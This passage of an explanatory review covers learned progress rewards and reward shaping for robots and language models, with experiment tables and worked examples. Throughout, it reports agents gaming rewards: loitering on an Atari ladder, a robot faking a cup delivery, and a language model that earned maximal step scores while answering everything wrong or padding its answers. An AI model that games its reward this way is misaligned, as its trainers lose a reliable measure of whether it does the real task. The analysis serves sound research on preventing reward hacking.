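Marklund and colleagues' best evidence from practice is a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which agents played Atari games using rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high when the agent climbed, and it stayed on the top rung instead of going on. It could stay there indefinitely but finish the level only once. Conflation would lead to this behavior, although a learned reward can overrate the top of a ladder for other reasons. In another game, Private Eye, the agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and sometimes jumped but missed him. Marklund and colleagues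 attribute the missed jumps to a different error, in which nearly catching the suspect is rewarded like catching him.

They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists start by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so and gradually extend the time. If the reward favours these short successes and stops when the patient is cured, the AI gets the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever. A provider would notice and correct this, but the AI might then pursue some other intermediate goal.

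### When the learned reward is an advantage

The reward V* fails in these examples because the agent receives it as a level at every step. If it received the discounted change in V* instead, in addition to the task's reward, it would have Laud's ideal shaping reward. In reinforcement learning this combination is called the *advantage* of an action:

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) = E[r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)].

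The advantage is zero for the best action and negative for any other. People's feedback sometimes resembles the advantage. According to Marklund and colleagues, a 2015 study by Ho and colleagues found that people often reward an action based on how it compares with the best one available.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox et al., 2024) studies learned rewards of this kind. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox's team found that using an exact advantage function as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged, as the policy-invariance theorem would suggest, but that agents did poorly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

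A likely reason is that there is so little room for error. Under an exact advantage function, the best route earns zero in total. If the cup robot waits in a state with a value of 0.9, with γ = 0.99, it earns −0.009 per step. If the learned reward for waiting is too high by 0.01, the robot instead earns 0.001 per step, more than the zero it gets for finishing. If the reward is slightly too low along the best route, the robot may do better by ending the episode early.

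The policy-invariance theorem offers no protection here, because a network that learns the advantage directly can make errors that don't correspond to any potential.

### Is overrating worse than underrating?

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares false positives, which reward behaviour that doesn't fulfil the instruction, with false negatives, which fail to reward behaviour that does.

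Huang and colleagues started from rewards that many researchers use to train agents to follow instructions. A vision-language model turns the agent's behaviour and the instruction into two lists of numbers, and the reward is their *cosine similarity*, which is high when the lists point in similar directions. This measure often doesn't reflect the order of events or whether they are complete. For example, an agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may earn a high reward for just picking up the tool. The similarity scores stayed high when Huang and colleagues reversed videos, swapped the order of two tasks or added "do not" to an instruction.

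Agents trained with these rewards did badly. In Minigrid, where an agent has to visit objects in a given order, agents trained with the two reward models scored 12.4 and 19.4. An agent with only the task's own reward scored 24.9, and one with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations scored 55.5.

To test false negatives and false positives separately, Huang and colleagues built two artificial reward models from the game's internal data. One gave no reward at some percentage of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of map locations. False positives lowered the agents' final scores more. However, a map has many more locations than subgoals, so the same percentage produced many more false positives than false negatives.

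Another test was in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to get through three rooms and leave by a door. All agents in the table received a bonus for novelty. The learning score is the area under the curve of total reward during training, so agents that learn sooner score higher.

| Extra progress reward | Learning score | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Accurate, in the right order | 0.608 | 100% |
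| Also small rewards near each subgoal | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Subgoals rewarded in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Small rewards near the subgoals did harm partly because an agent could earn them while falling off a cliff. When subgoals earned reward in any order, the agent kept going to the exit door without the key that opens it. Completing every subgoal would still have earned the highest total reward, but most agents never learned to do so.

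Huang and colleagues treat the agent with no progress reward as a case of complete false negatives and conclude that false positives are worse. The comparison shows more directly that a misleading progress reward can be worse than none. The agent with no progress reward still had the novelty bonus to guide it, and agents with neither failed every time.

Even when the progress reward was accurate, using it without the novelty bonus led to a success rate of 100% but a learning score of only 0.287. The progress reward encouraged the agent to follow an expert's instructions, while agents with only the novelty bonus found a shortcut that the expert had not suggested.

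The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Huang and colleagues use an existing upper limit on how far an agent can fall short of the best policy. For a score h that is never too high to be justified by looking one step ahead,

max over actions of E[r + γh(s′)] ≥ h(s),

one part of this limit disappears. For scores that are too high they could find no simple limit, but this doesn't show that the actual loss is large.

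Overrating is still likely to be worse than underrating in many tasks, because an agent keeps returning to an overrated state, so the error affects a growing share of its experience. If the estimator underrates a useful state, the agent may find another route or learn the state's worth from the task's own reward. This protection fails when the estimator replaces the task's reward. In the cup example, the false finish scored 0.95 and beat the true finish, which scored only 0.80. The true finish would have won if the estimator had given it a score of 1.

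### A stricter reward

Huang and colleagues propose a reward called BiMI, short for Binary Mutual Information, that reduces false positives at the risk of missing some successes. For an instruction l, it is

max(1[similarity ≥ q] − p(l), 0).

The term 1[similarity ≥ q] is 1 if the similarity reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The designer sets q so that about 90% of examples of correct behaviour pass. After the agent earns the reward, the program moves on to the next instruction, so the agent can't collect it repeatedly by staying close to a subgoal.

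The term p(l) is the share of time steps in the previous round of training at which the model classified the instruction as fulfilled. If the model classified "climb the ladder" as fulfilled in 5% of steps, the agent gets a reward of 0.95 for it. If the share was 60%, some of those classifications are probably wrong, and the agent gets only 0.40.

The next table shows the results for one of the reward models, which judges a single image at a time.

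| Reward added to the task's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

BiMI tripled the score in Minigrid, but a novelty bonus without any vision-language model did better. Adding BiMI to the novelty bonus helped a lot only in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, a survival game, agents with BiMI did worse than agents with no added reward. They have to repeat actions such as drinking, and BiMI gives less reward for anything that happens often. The fixed list of instructions also left out emergencies such as zombie attacks, so even perfect detection of when an agent had followed an instruction might not have helped.

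Crafter also shows that a reward model can do well on an accuracy test and still harm learning. On test examples, 98% of the behaviour that this model accepted was correct, yet it nearly halved the agent's score. The poor instructions explain some of this drop. Huang and colleagues also point out that a learning agent gets into situations unlike the test examples, where false positives are much more common.

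### Errors that help

Whether an error does harm also depends on what the policy already tends to do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for *policy gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The rewards in the paper score a language model's complete answers, so the analysis applies most directly to partial credit for a finished attempt.

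In the simplest version of their model, each answer y has a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. During training, the logit changes at the rate

π(y) × [r(y) − average reward],

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer. An answer can therefore gain ground quickly because it is very good or because it is already common.

Suppose a policy gives the best answer 1% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. The logit of the best answer rises at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The logit of the mediocre answer rises at 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer is then rare and only slightly better than average, so learning almost stops.

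If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer is above it, so training moves straight towards that answer. Shang and colleagues prove that such an error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

They also identify two kinds of error that make little difference. One is a wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average, because training normally makes answers with below-average scores less likely anyway. The other is a wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never gives. But in their proof, how rare the answer must be for the error to be harmless depends on training time. The probability threshold shrinks exponentially as training continues, so an overrated answer that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

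The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. One reward gave partial credit of 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other was all-or-nothing, giving 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. In other cases with one much easier constraint, partial credit taught both quickly and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards usually worked.

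This is consistent with the Pacman experiment, where a reward for each pellet sped up learning. An all-or-nothing reward can work only if the policy sometimes succeeds by chance, and an untrained cup robot almost never does. It also matters whether partial success leads towards full success. Shang and colleagues found that a mediocre answer need not hold the policy back if it resembles the best one in the features the policy uses.

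An estimator's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will train an agent. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and measured the improvement with another reward model, which stood in for the true reward. They also tried a measure of accuracy that ignores mistakes when all the worse answers score below the policy's average. This measure usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

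### In what sense is this misspecification?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives an exact test for whether two rewards can conflict. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under the two rewards. The rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In the cup example, replacing the task's reward with the change in estimated progress makes the training reward hackable, because switching from the true finish to the false one raises the training reward from 0.80 to 0.95 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0. Potential-based shaping with zero potential at the end shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so no switch between policies can raise the training return while lowering the true return, however wrong the estimator is. By this test, the shaped reward isn't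 misspecified, even if it makes learning slow.

The weighted sum is hackable even with β = 1, when a true finish earns 1.80 and a false one earns 0.95. Suppose the robot is still learning and delivers the cup in half its attempts, scoring 0 in the rest. It earns 0.90 on average but could earn 0.95 by faking every delivery. Faking earns more until the robot succeeds in about 53% of its attempts. A reward can therefore mislead an agent that isn't yet good at the task, even if the best policy under that reward is to do the task correctly.

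Reward hacking is hard to avoid. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* shows that if the set of policies includes every stochastic policy, two rewards are always hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them treats all policies as equal. With a finite set of policies, a simplified reward can be safe. Suppose a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to its owner, and its progress reward counts the rooms it has cleaned. Any two rooms are worth more than any single room, so a higher count always means more value to the owner. If the kitchen were worth 3, cleaning the attic and bedroom would earn a higher count than cleaning the kitchen alone but would be worth only 2.5.

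The definition requires only that a harmful change of policy exist, and training may never make that change. The robot that counts rooms would still clean all three if it had time, since this earns the most under either reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' reward was also highest for completing every subgoal, but most of them ended up at a locked door without the key.

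## How well do learned progress estimators train robots?

In most experiments, robots learn faster or succeed more often with a learned progress estimator than with an end-of-task reward alone. The gain in success rate ranges from about 1 to 37 percentage points, though in a few tests the estimator made robots perform worse. The results depend heavily on what the estimator scores as progress, which depends on how its developers labelled the training videos.

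### Four sources of labels

The cheapest label is elapsed time. In a successful demonstration that runs from t₀ to t₁, the frame at time t gets the label

y = (t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀).

Nobody has to annotate the frames in between, so developers can use thousands of hours of video. But the formula counts all elapsed time as progress. Suppose a demonstration for the cup robot lasts 20 seconds, and the operator hesitates in front of the table from second 5 to second 10. The labels rise from 0.25 to 0.50 while nothing changes. An estimator that sees one image at a time will learn roughly the average, 0.375, for that view. An estimator that also sees recent frames can learn to count standing still as progress, and would then reward a robot for waiting.

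Other developers divide the task into stages and mark where each one starts and ends. If a task has n stages and k are complete, the label is

y = k/n + (1/n) × (share of the current stage's time that has passed).

A pause now distorts the labels only within its own stage, but the formula gives every stage the same weight. If the cup robot's task has two stages, fetching the cup (five actions) and delivering it (ten actions), each action in the first stage adds twice as much progress as each action in the second. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each stage by how long it usually takes. Both methods use a fixed list of stages, which fits badly when a task has several good solutions.

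Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, compared progress labels based on time with labels based on completed stages in ALFRED, a set of simulated household tasks. The policy learned by imitating demonstrations, with predicting its own progress as an additional training task. In familiar rooms, it completed 2.4% of tasks without progress labels, 2.1% with time labels and 3.4% with stage-based estimates. In unfamiliar rooms, it never completed more than 0.2%. These rates are too low to support strong conclusions, and the policy never received the estimates as reward.

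A third kind of label records which of two frames is further along, or by how much. These labels usually come from the order of the frames, so a later frame still counts as more progress. *A Progressive Training Strategy for Embodied Vision-Language Models to Mitigate Spatio-Temporal Hallucinations* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that, when comparing two images, vision-language models also tend to choose the second as closer to completion, whatever it shows. The gap in accuracy between forward and reversed pairs was over 70%. Training on written explanations, with as many reversed pairs as forward ones, cut the gap to 6.53%. A model with this bias can report progress both for a move and for its reverse. This breaks the zero-sum loop condition, so a robot can earn reward by going back and forth.

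The last option is to prompt a general vision-language model without training it. A developer can ask what percentage of the task is complete, or ask whether the task is complete and use the probability the model assigns to "true". The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes such scores as rough indications of whether the image fits the goal, which usually need rescaling or a threshold before they can serve as reward. Near misses are a particular problem because they look much like successes. Tan and colleagues asked models to classify 180 real robot attempts as successful, partly successful or failed. GPT-5 got 83.9% right but often mistook near misses for successes. The team's own model, Robo-Dopamine, also got 83.9% with one camera, and 92.8% with several.

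Many systems combine these sources. Robometer learns from time labels on expert demonstrations, success labels, and comparisons of whole attempts, so it can also learn from failed attempts. RoboReward learns from scores for whole attempts. Its training data include extra failures made by cutting successful videos short or pairing them with the wrong instruction. Large Reward Models are vision-language models that learn to score progress and final outcomes. According to Wang and colleagues, the coarse scales of RoboReward and Large Reward Models can hide small improvements.

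### Why reversed video is a poor substitute for mistakes

Progress almost never falls in a successful demonstration, so an estimator trained only on successes has few, if any, examples of setbacks. ReWiND, another robot reward model, addresses this by playing parts of demonstrations backwards and labelling them with falling progress.

If we reverse a video of the cup robot picking up its cup, the arm lowers the cup gently to the table, opens the gripper and withdraws. In a real mistake, the cup slips and lands on its side or on the floor, and the empty gripper keeps moving towards the sink. The reversed video can't show this because all its frames come from a successful attempt. *Event2Reward* makes this objection, and Wang and colleagues add that reversed video can be physically implausible and may not resemble how robots recover from mistakes.

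The estimator may also learn to associate a retreating arm with lost progress. It would then penalize a robot for backing away from a jammed plug to try again, even though that may be the right thing to do. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that implausible failures can leave artefacts in the training data that a policy can exploit.

### Measuring change against what remains

Robo-Dopamine compares images from before and after a movement. Its training data came from about 3,400 hours of video of robots, simulations and people, which yielded 35 million examples. Human annotators marked the key moments in each demonstration, and each stage between those moments counted as an equal share of the progress.

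The model sees the start, the goal and the two images it has to compare, from several cameras where possible. It then predicts a "hop", which measures a gain against the progress still missing and a loss against the progress already made:

H = (Φ(after) − Φ(before)) / (1 − Φ(before)) for a gain,

H = (Φ(after) − Φ(before)) / Φ(before) for a loss.

Going from 0.6 to 0.8 is a hop of 0.5 because the robot makes half of the remaining progress. Going from 0.6 to 0.3 is a hop of −0.5 because it loses half of the progress it had made. A running total of plain differences can rise above 1 or fall below 0, but one built from hops always stays between 0 and 1.

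The running total can still drift. Suppose a robot stands still at an estimated progress of 0.95 and the model makes errors of +0.1 and −0.1 equally often. A positive error adds 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and a negative one subtracts 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the total sinks. At 0.05 the same errors make it rise, which means random errors pull the total towards the middle. Robo-Dopamine therefore averages the total with two other estimates, one from comparing the current image directly with the start and one from comparing it with the goal.

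Before training a robot on a new task, Tan and colleagues adapt the model with one human demonstration. The table shows their results. "Attempts needed" is the number of attempts it took to reach 80% of the final success rate.

| | Imitating 50 demonstrations | End-of-task reward | Robo-Dopamine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success, 10 simulated tasks | 31.5% | 79.9% | 81.0% |
| Attempts needed, simulated | – | 560 | 395 |
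| Success, 8 real tasks | 9.8% | 68.0% | 95.2% |
| Attempts needed, real | – | 183 | 150 |

In simulation, training with the estimator took about 30% fewer attempts and reached nearly the same final result, much like training with the food-pellet reward in Pacman. On real robots, the estimator raised the final success rate by 27 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from a difference in learning algorithms, since Tan and colleagues describe the real-robot baseline as ConRFT and their own method as Cal-QL.

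They also say that policies went from near zero to 95% success within about 150 attempts, or an hour of robot time. But in their table, the robots had reached only 80% of their final success rate by then, which would be a success rate of about 76%.

In further tests on three of the real tasks, removing parts of the system lowered its success rate. The full system succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% using only the running total, 65.7% using only the comparison to the start, and 62.5% using only the comparison to the goal. Without the demonstration of the new task, the success rate was 63.2%, and the estimator sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalized good ones.

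### Keeping a list of finished steps

One image may not show what has already happened, so Zhang, Cheng and colleagues built R²VLM to read video a few seconds at a time. The model carries forward a written list of the task's steps, marked as finished or unfinished.

Its training data also discourage it from simply tracking time. For some videos, the developers wrote a false task description that matches the first few steps and then diverges from what the video shows. The correct progress estimate stops rising at that point, even though the video continues.

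R²VLM's average error was 2.19 points out of 100 in ALFRED, compared with 27.87 for the general model it started from. On Ego4D, a collection of real first-person video, its error was 19.25 points. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues attribute the larger error on Ego4D to messier scenes and to people doing the same task in different ways.

In the reinforcement learning test, a policy that could already follow some instructions in a simulated house was trained for another 50,000 steps. The reward was the change in estimated progress after each action. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

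| Reward | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No further training | 55% | 50% | 40% | 23% | 42% |
| 1 for each finished step | 55% | 50% | 40% | 23% | 42% |
| General model (Qwen2.5-VL) | 65% | 35% | 25% | 23% | 37% |
| R²VLM | 70% | 60% | 45% | 23% | 50% |

With R²VLM, the policy improved on tasks of two to four steps. With the untrained general model, it improved on the shortest tasks but got worse on longer ones. The baseline rewards every finished step, which makes it stronger than a reward given only at the end of the task, but it didn't raise the completion rate.

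The completion rates for two to four steps are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 test tasks of each length. If so, the rise from 55% to 70% means three more completed tasks. The experiment also used the kind of simulated house where R²VLM's estimates are most accurate, so it provides little evidence about training with an error of 19 points.

### Learning from real setbacks

Event2Reward, the newest of these systems, uses real mistakes instead of reversed video. It draws on about 100,000 recordings of robots, including many failures. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators independently marked events such as stalls, setbacks and recoveries. On one set of 8,146 recordings, they agreed on the main type of event 87.56% of the time.

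No annotator has to say how much progress a dropped cup costs, only that there is less of it after the drop than before. Successful demonstrations with time labels set the overall scale from 0 to 1, and the events constrain the order of scores within a recording. For a setback followed by a recovery, the training penalty is

max(0, p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m)²,

where p is the score during the setback and m is a safety margin. Suppose the model scores 0.60 before the cup slips and 0.62 after the robot has picked it up again, and m is 0.05. The score while the cup lies on the table should then be at most 0.55. A score of 0.65 would incur a penalty of 0.1² = 0.01.

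To test whether the events mattered, the developers trained several versions of the estimator from the same starting point and used each to train policies on four simulated tasks. They measured average success over the whole of training, which is higher when policies learn early. It was 36.7% with time labels and events and 19.6% with time labels alone. Time labels with comparisons of which attempt went better overall gave 19.4%, so the comparisons did not help. A version trained on the same mix of data without the penalty for misordered scores reached 19.1%, so the extra data does not explain the gain from events.

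The main experiment covered 40 simulated robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, divided into four groups. Each robot started with the same pretrained policy and learned corrections to it over 200,000 steps, or 1.2 million for the LIBERO-10 group. Every learned reward was added to the simulator's own success reward.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
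| End of task only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% | 48.0% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% | 62.5% |

Robo-Dopamine and Robometer each raised the average by about three or four points but lowered performance in two of the four groups. Event2Reward raised the average by 18 points and came first in every group.

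Event2Reward's developers reported these figures, and they had a reason to want their model to win. They gave Robometer the same 200 recordings of the target tasks as their own model, but gave Robo-Dopamine only one demonstration per task, as its procedure prescribes. Robometer's results on LIBERO-10 also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 19 points. Still, a shortage of examples can't explain the whole gap, because in the Object group Event2Reward reached 67.0% with 40 recordings, more than Robometer reached with 200.

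The developers gave real robots 30 minutes of training per task and ran each combination three times. The table shows the average success rates after training.

| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three other handling tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of task only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Here Robometer was clearly better than the end-of-task reward. In one further run of each method, a robot with Event2Reward took 15 minutes to reach ten successful plug insertions in a row, while a robot with only the end-of-task reward took about 45 minutes.

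ReWiND and RoboReward also tested their models by training policies, according to the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues warn that success rates in such tests depend on how the robot explores, the policy's architecture and how each attempt is reset. Success rates from different papers therefore can't show which estimator is best.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Other researchers have measured only how well models predict progress. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 vision-language models by showing them a demonstration of a task and a single image from partway through the task, then asking what percentage of the task was complete. The benchmark has 3,325 such images.

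GPT-5 put the images in nearly the right order when the demonstration consisted of pictures, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 is perfect). The correlation fell to 0.56 with written steps, which are harder because the model has to work out their effects. In one example, the robot handles the lid of a pot in step 1 and again in step 4, and the two moments differ in whether it has already taken a pumpkin out and put it on a plate.

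Many models also did worse when the image and the demonstration were shot from different camera angles. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large model, the correlation was 0.84 with the same camera and 0.51 with different cameras. Most models gave a progress percentage even when the image didn't come from the demonstrated task.

The scores of many models also clustered at a few values, such as 0%, 50% and 100%, which would matter a great deal for a difference reward. If a model scores everything between the start and the finish as 50%, the robot gets no reward for most of its progress, then a large one when the score jumps. That would be little better than an end-of-task reward, and the jump might come in the wrong place.

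Training improved predictions more than model size did. A model with only 3 billion parameters, trained on 45,000 examples, reached correlations of 0.90 when given pictures and 0.64 when given written steps. The benchmark measures only prediction, so these results don't show how well any of the models would train a robot.

### When an image fits two stages

Suppose a robot has to take a medicine bottle from a bin, scan it and place it in a basket. An image shows its arm between bin and basket with nothing in the gripper. The robot may not have started yet (progress 0.1), or it may have just put the bottle down (progress 0.9). If both are equally likely, an estimator trained to minimize squared error chooses the x that minimizes

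½(x − 0.1)² + ½(x − 0.9)²,

which is x = 0.5. That is the score for a robot holding a bottle up to be scanned, the one thing that the image rules out. Used as reward, this average would also pay the robot 0.4 for moving from a view that is clearly worth 0.1 to one that is ambiguous, without any progress on the task.

Wang and colleagues built an estimator, REMORA, to avoid this. It assigns a probability to each of 201 progress values and keeps a running memory of earlier images. In the example, the probabilities would have one peak at 0.1 and another at 0.9. REMORA picks the peak closest to its previous estimate, so if that estimate was 0.85, the new one is 0.9. But if REMORA starts following the wrong peak, this rule tends to keep it there.

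REMORA's developers tested it on their own dataset, ReSTEP, which has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels and medicine bottles. Annotators marked every frame in which something went wrong, such as an empty grasp or a dropped object. In all 263 recordings with mistakes, the robot recovers and finishes the task, so ReSTEP has no examples of a robot ultimately failing.

The "correct" progress during a mistake is partly a convention. The target falls steadily throughout the mistake, and never faster than it was rising before. If progress was rising by 0.002 per frame and had reached 0.6, a 50-frame mistake lowers it to 0.5, whether the robot missed its grasp or dropped the bottle.

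The comparison was with SARM, an earlier model that learns from annotated stages. Wang and colleagues trained SARM on the same targets. Error is measured in points out of 100.

| Task | Model | Average error | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parcels | REMORA | 1.10 | 0.999 |
| Parcels | SARM | 1.77 | 0.988 |
| Bottles | REMORA | 3.31 | 0.959 |
| Bottles | REMORA, median instead of nearest peak | 6.04 | 0.870 |
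| Bottles | SARM | 3.47 | 0.978 |

Choosing the nearest peak nearly halved REMORA's error on the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test recordings contain mistakes. It made almost no difference on the parcel task, where only one of the 196 test recordings contains a mistake. On bottles, REMORA had a slightly lower error than SARM, but SARM ordered the frames better. REMORA's estimates were much smoother on both tasks.

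These averages are weak evidence of how well either model handles setbacks, because mistakes take up only about 3% of the annotated bottle frames. A model could miss most of them and still have a low average error. Wang and colleagues tested REMORA only as a monitor and trained no policy with it, so how well it works as a reward is unknown.

### Do better estimates train better robots?

According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers evaluate an estimator by checking whether its scores match reference scores, whether it orders frames and attempts correctly, whether its output responds to the instruction, and whether it indicates when progress can't be judged. The survey does not include any measure that experiments have shown to predict how well a policy will learn.

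A common test is the rank correlation between estimated progress and the order of frames in a successful video. An estimator that only measured elapsed time would get a perfect score. This is a serious weakness because the evaluators that Liang and colleagues tested tended to track elapsed time.

A learned progress estimator can score well on videos without helping robots learn. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the largest version of Robo-Dopamine had a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.94 on LIBERO videos, far ahead of two earlier models. Yet in Event2Reward's LIBERO experiments, robots trained with Robo-Dopamine did no better than robots trained without it in two of the four groups. The videos in Tan and colleagues' tests show successful demonstrations, but a robot in training spends much of its time failing.

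Testing whether an estimator scores setbacks in the right order isn't enough either, because such a test doesn't measure how much the scores vary. One version of Event2Reward was trained on events alone, without time labels. It put more of the marked setbacks in the right order than any other version (58.9%, against 54.5% for the full combination), but policies learned less from it. Its scores varied by only 0.002 on average within a recording, so the robot received almost no reward.

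For training with a difference reward, it makes more sense to measure errors in the estimated change in progress from one moment to the next. R²VLM's average error in this change was 2.17 points and its reward helped, while the general model's was 10.67 points and its reward did harm. But this compares only two estimators. A proper test would train policies on the same tasks with many estimators, as Shang and colleagues did with reward models for language models.

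### Have robots exploited their estimators?

When Tan and colleagues removed potential-based shaping from Robo-Dopamine, success on three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, as the robots stalled in states that were "good enough".

The success rates don't show whether the robots were exploiting errors in the estimator or avoiding the risk of losing progress. To tell these apart, we would need the estimator's scores for the states where the robots stalled and for the finished task.

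Most of these experiments were unlikely to reveal an exploit. Event2Reward added potential-based shaping to a separate success reward, so a false high score couldn't increase a robot's total return. Real robots trained for an hour or less, often starting from policies that already did part of the task, so they had little time to discover strange behaviour that happens to score well.

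## Do step-by-step progress rewards help language models learn?

Progress rewards can help a language model learn faster, but step scores can teach it to stop solving problems. In 2024 experiments, small models with progress rewards needed about a fifth as much training on maths problems as models rewarded only for the final answer. In a 2026 experiment, a model rewarded only with step scores earned the maximum score while getting every answer wrong. The result depends on what the step scores measure, how the program combines them, and whether the model is also rewarded for the final answer.

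### From robot movements to lines of text

When a language model works through a maths problem, the state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next piece of text, which is added to the state without changing anything else. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action, and notes that training usually omits discounting (γ = 1) because answers have a limited length. Step rewards need larger units, so in *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) count each line as a step.

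An end-of-task reward compares the final answer with the known correct answer. If a 20-line solution goes wrong in line 15, the reward of 0 counts against all 20 lines equally, including the 14 good ones. A *process reward model* is a network that scores every step, so training can treat good and bad lines differently.

### What can a step score mean?

Suppose a model has to add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and, after a few lines, has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer. The table gives made-up scores for four possible next lines.

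| Next line | Is it correct? | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Change in that chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeats the question | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pairs the numbers so that each pair adds up to 101 | Yes | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| Counts 49 pairs instead of 50 | No | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Gives the wrong birth year for the mathematician Gauss | No | 0.5 | 0 |

Only the last column measures progress. A model rewarded either for correct lines or for its chance of success can earn reward by repeating the question.

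The chance of success after a line also depends on the quality of everything before it. In one of Setlur and colleagues' examples, a program searches for a solution by keeping the partial solutions with the best chances. It keeps a line that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20, because the harmful line continues a partial solution that was already more promising.

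People usually provide the labels for correctness. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Lightman and colleagues had annotators judge each step of many solutions, producing the PRM800K dataset. A program can label the chance of success by having a model finish the solution several times from the same point and calculating the share of attempts that reach the right answer.

These automatic labels are cheaper but noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from ten attempts has a standard deviation of 0.16. The difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of 0.22, so a line that changes nothing will often look like clear progress or a clear mistake. Using 100 attempts per estimate reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.07, but takes ten times as much computation.

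Before Setlur and colleagues' work, process reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning. Setlur and colleagues argued that these models should reward how much each step changes the chance of success, instead of the step's correctness or the chance itself, because a language model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect lines on its way to an answer.

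### Adding up the steps

Suppose the chance of success is 0.2 at the start and 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 after the first three lines. The changes are 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.7. If the model inserts ten more lines that leave the chance at 0.5, the total is still 0.7.

If a model earns the raw score of each line, it can increase its total reward by padding. At 0.9 per line, five lines earn 4.5 and twenty earn 18. A robot rewarded at each step for its current level of progress has the same problem, because it can collect reward by waiting.

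Subtracting 1 from every score creates the opposite problem. If each line originally scores 0.9, five lines then total −0.5 and twenty total −2, so the model gets the highest reward by writing almost nothing. Averaging the scores doesn't prevent padding either. If two difficult lines each score 0.6, adding eight trivial lines that each score 1 raises the average from 0.6 to 0.92.

To see why changes are safer, let q₀ be the chance of success before the first line and qᵢ the chance after line i. Once the answer is complete, it is either right or wrong, so the last value, qₙ, is 1 or 0. The changes add up to

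(q₁ − q₀) + (q₂ − q₁) + … + (qₙ − qₙ₋₁) = qₙ − q₀ = outcome − q₀.

The intermediate values cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, so the total reward is the outcome minus q₀. In the example, the total is 0.8 if the final answer is right and −0.2 if it is wrong. The model can't affect q₀ by what it writes, so rewarding exact changes ranks complete answers in the same order as rewarding the outcome does.

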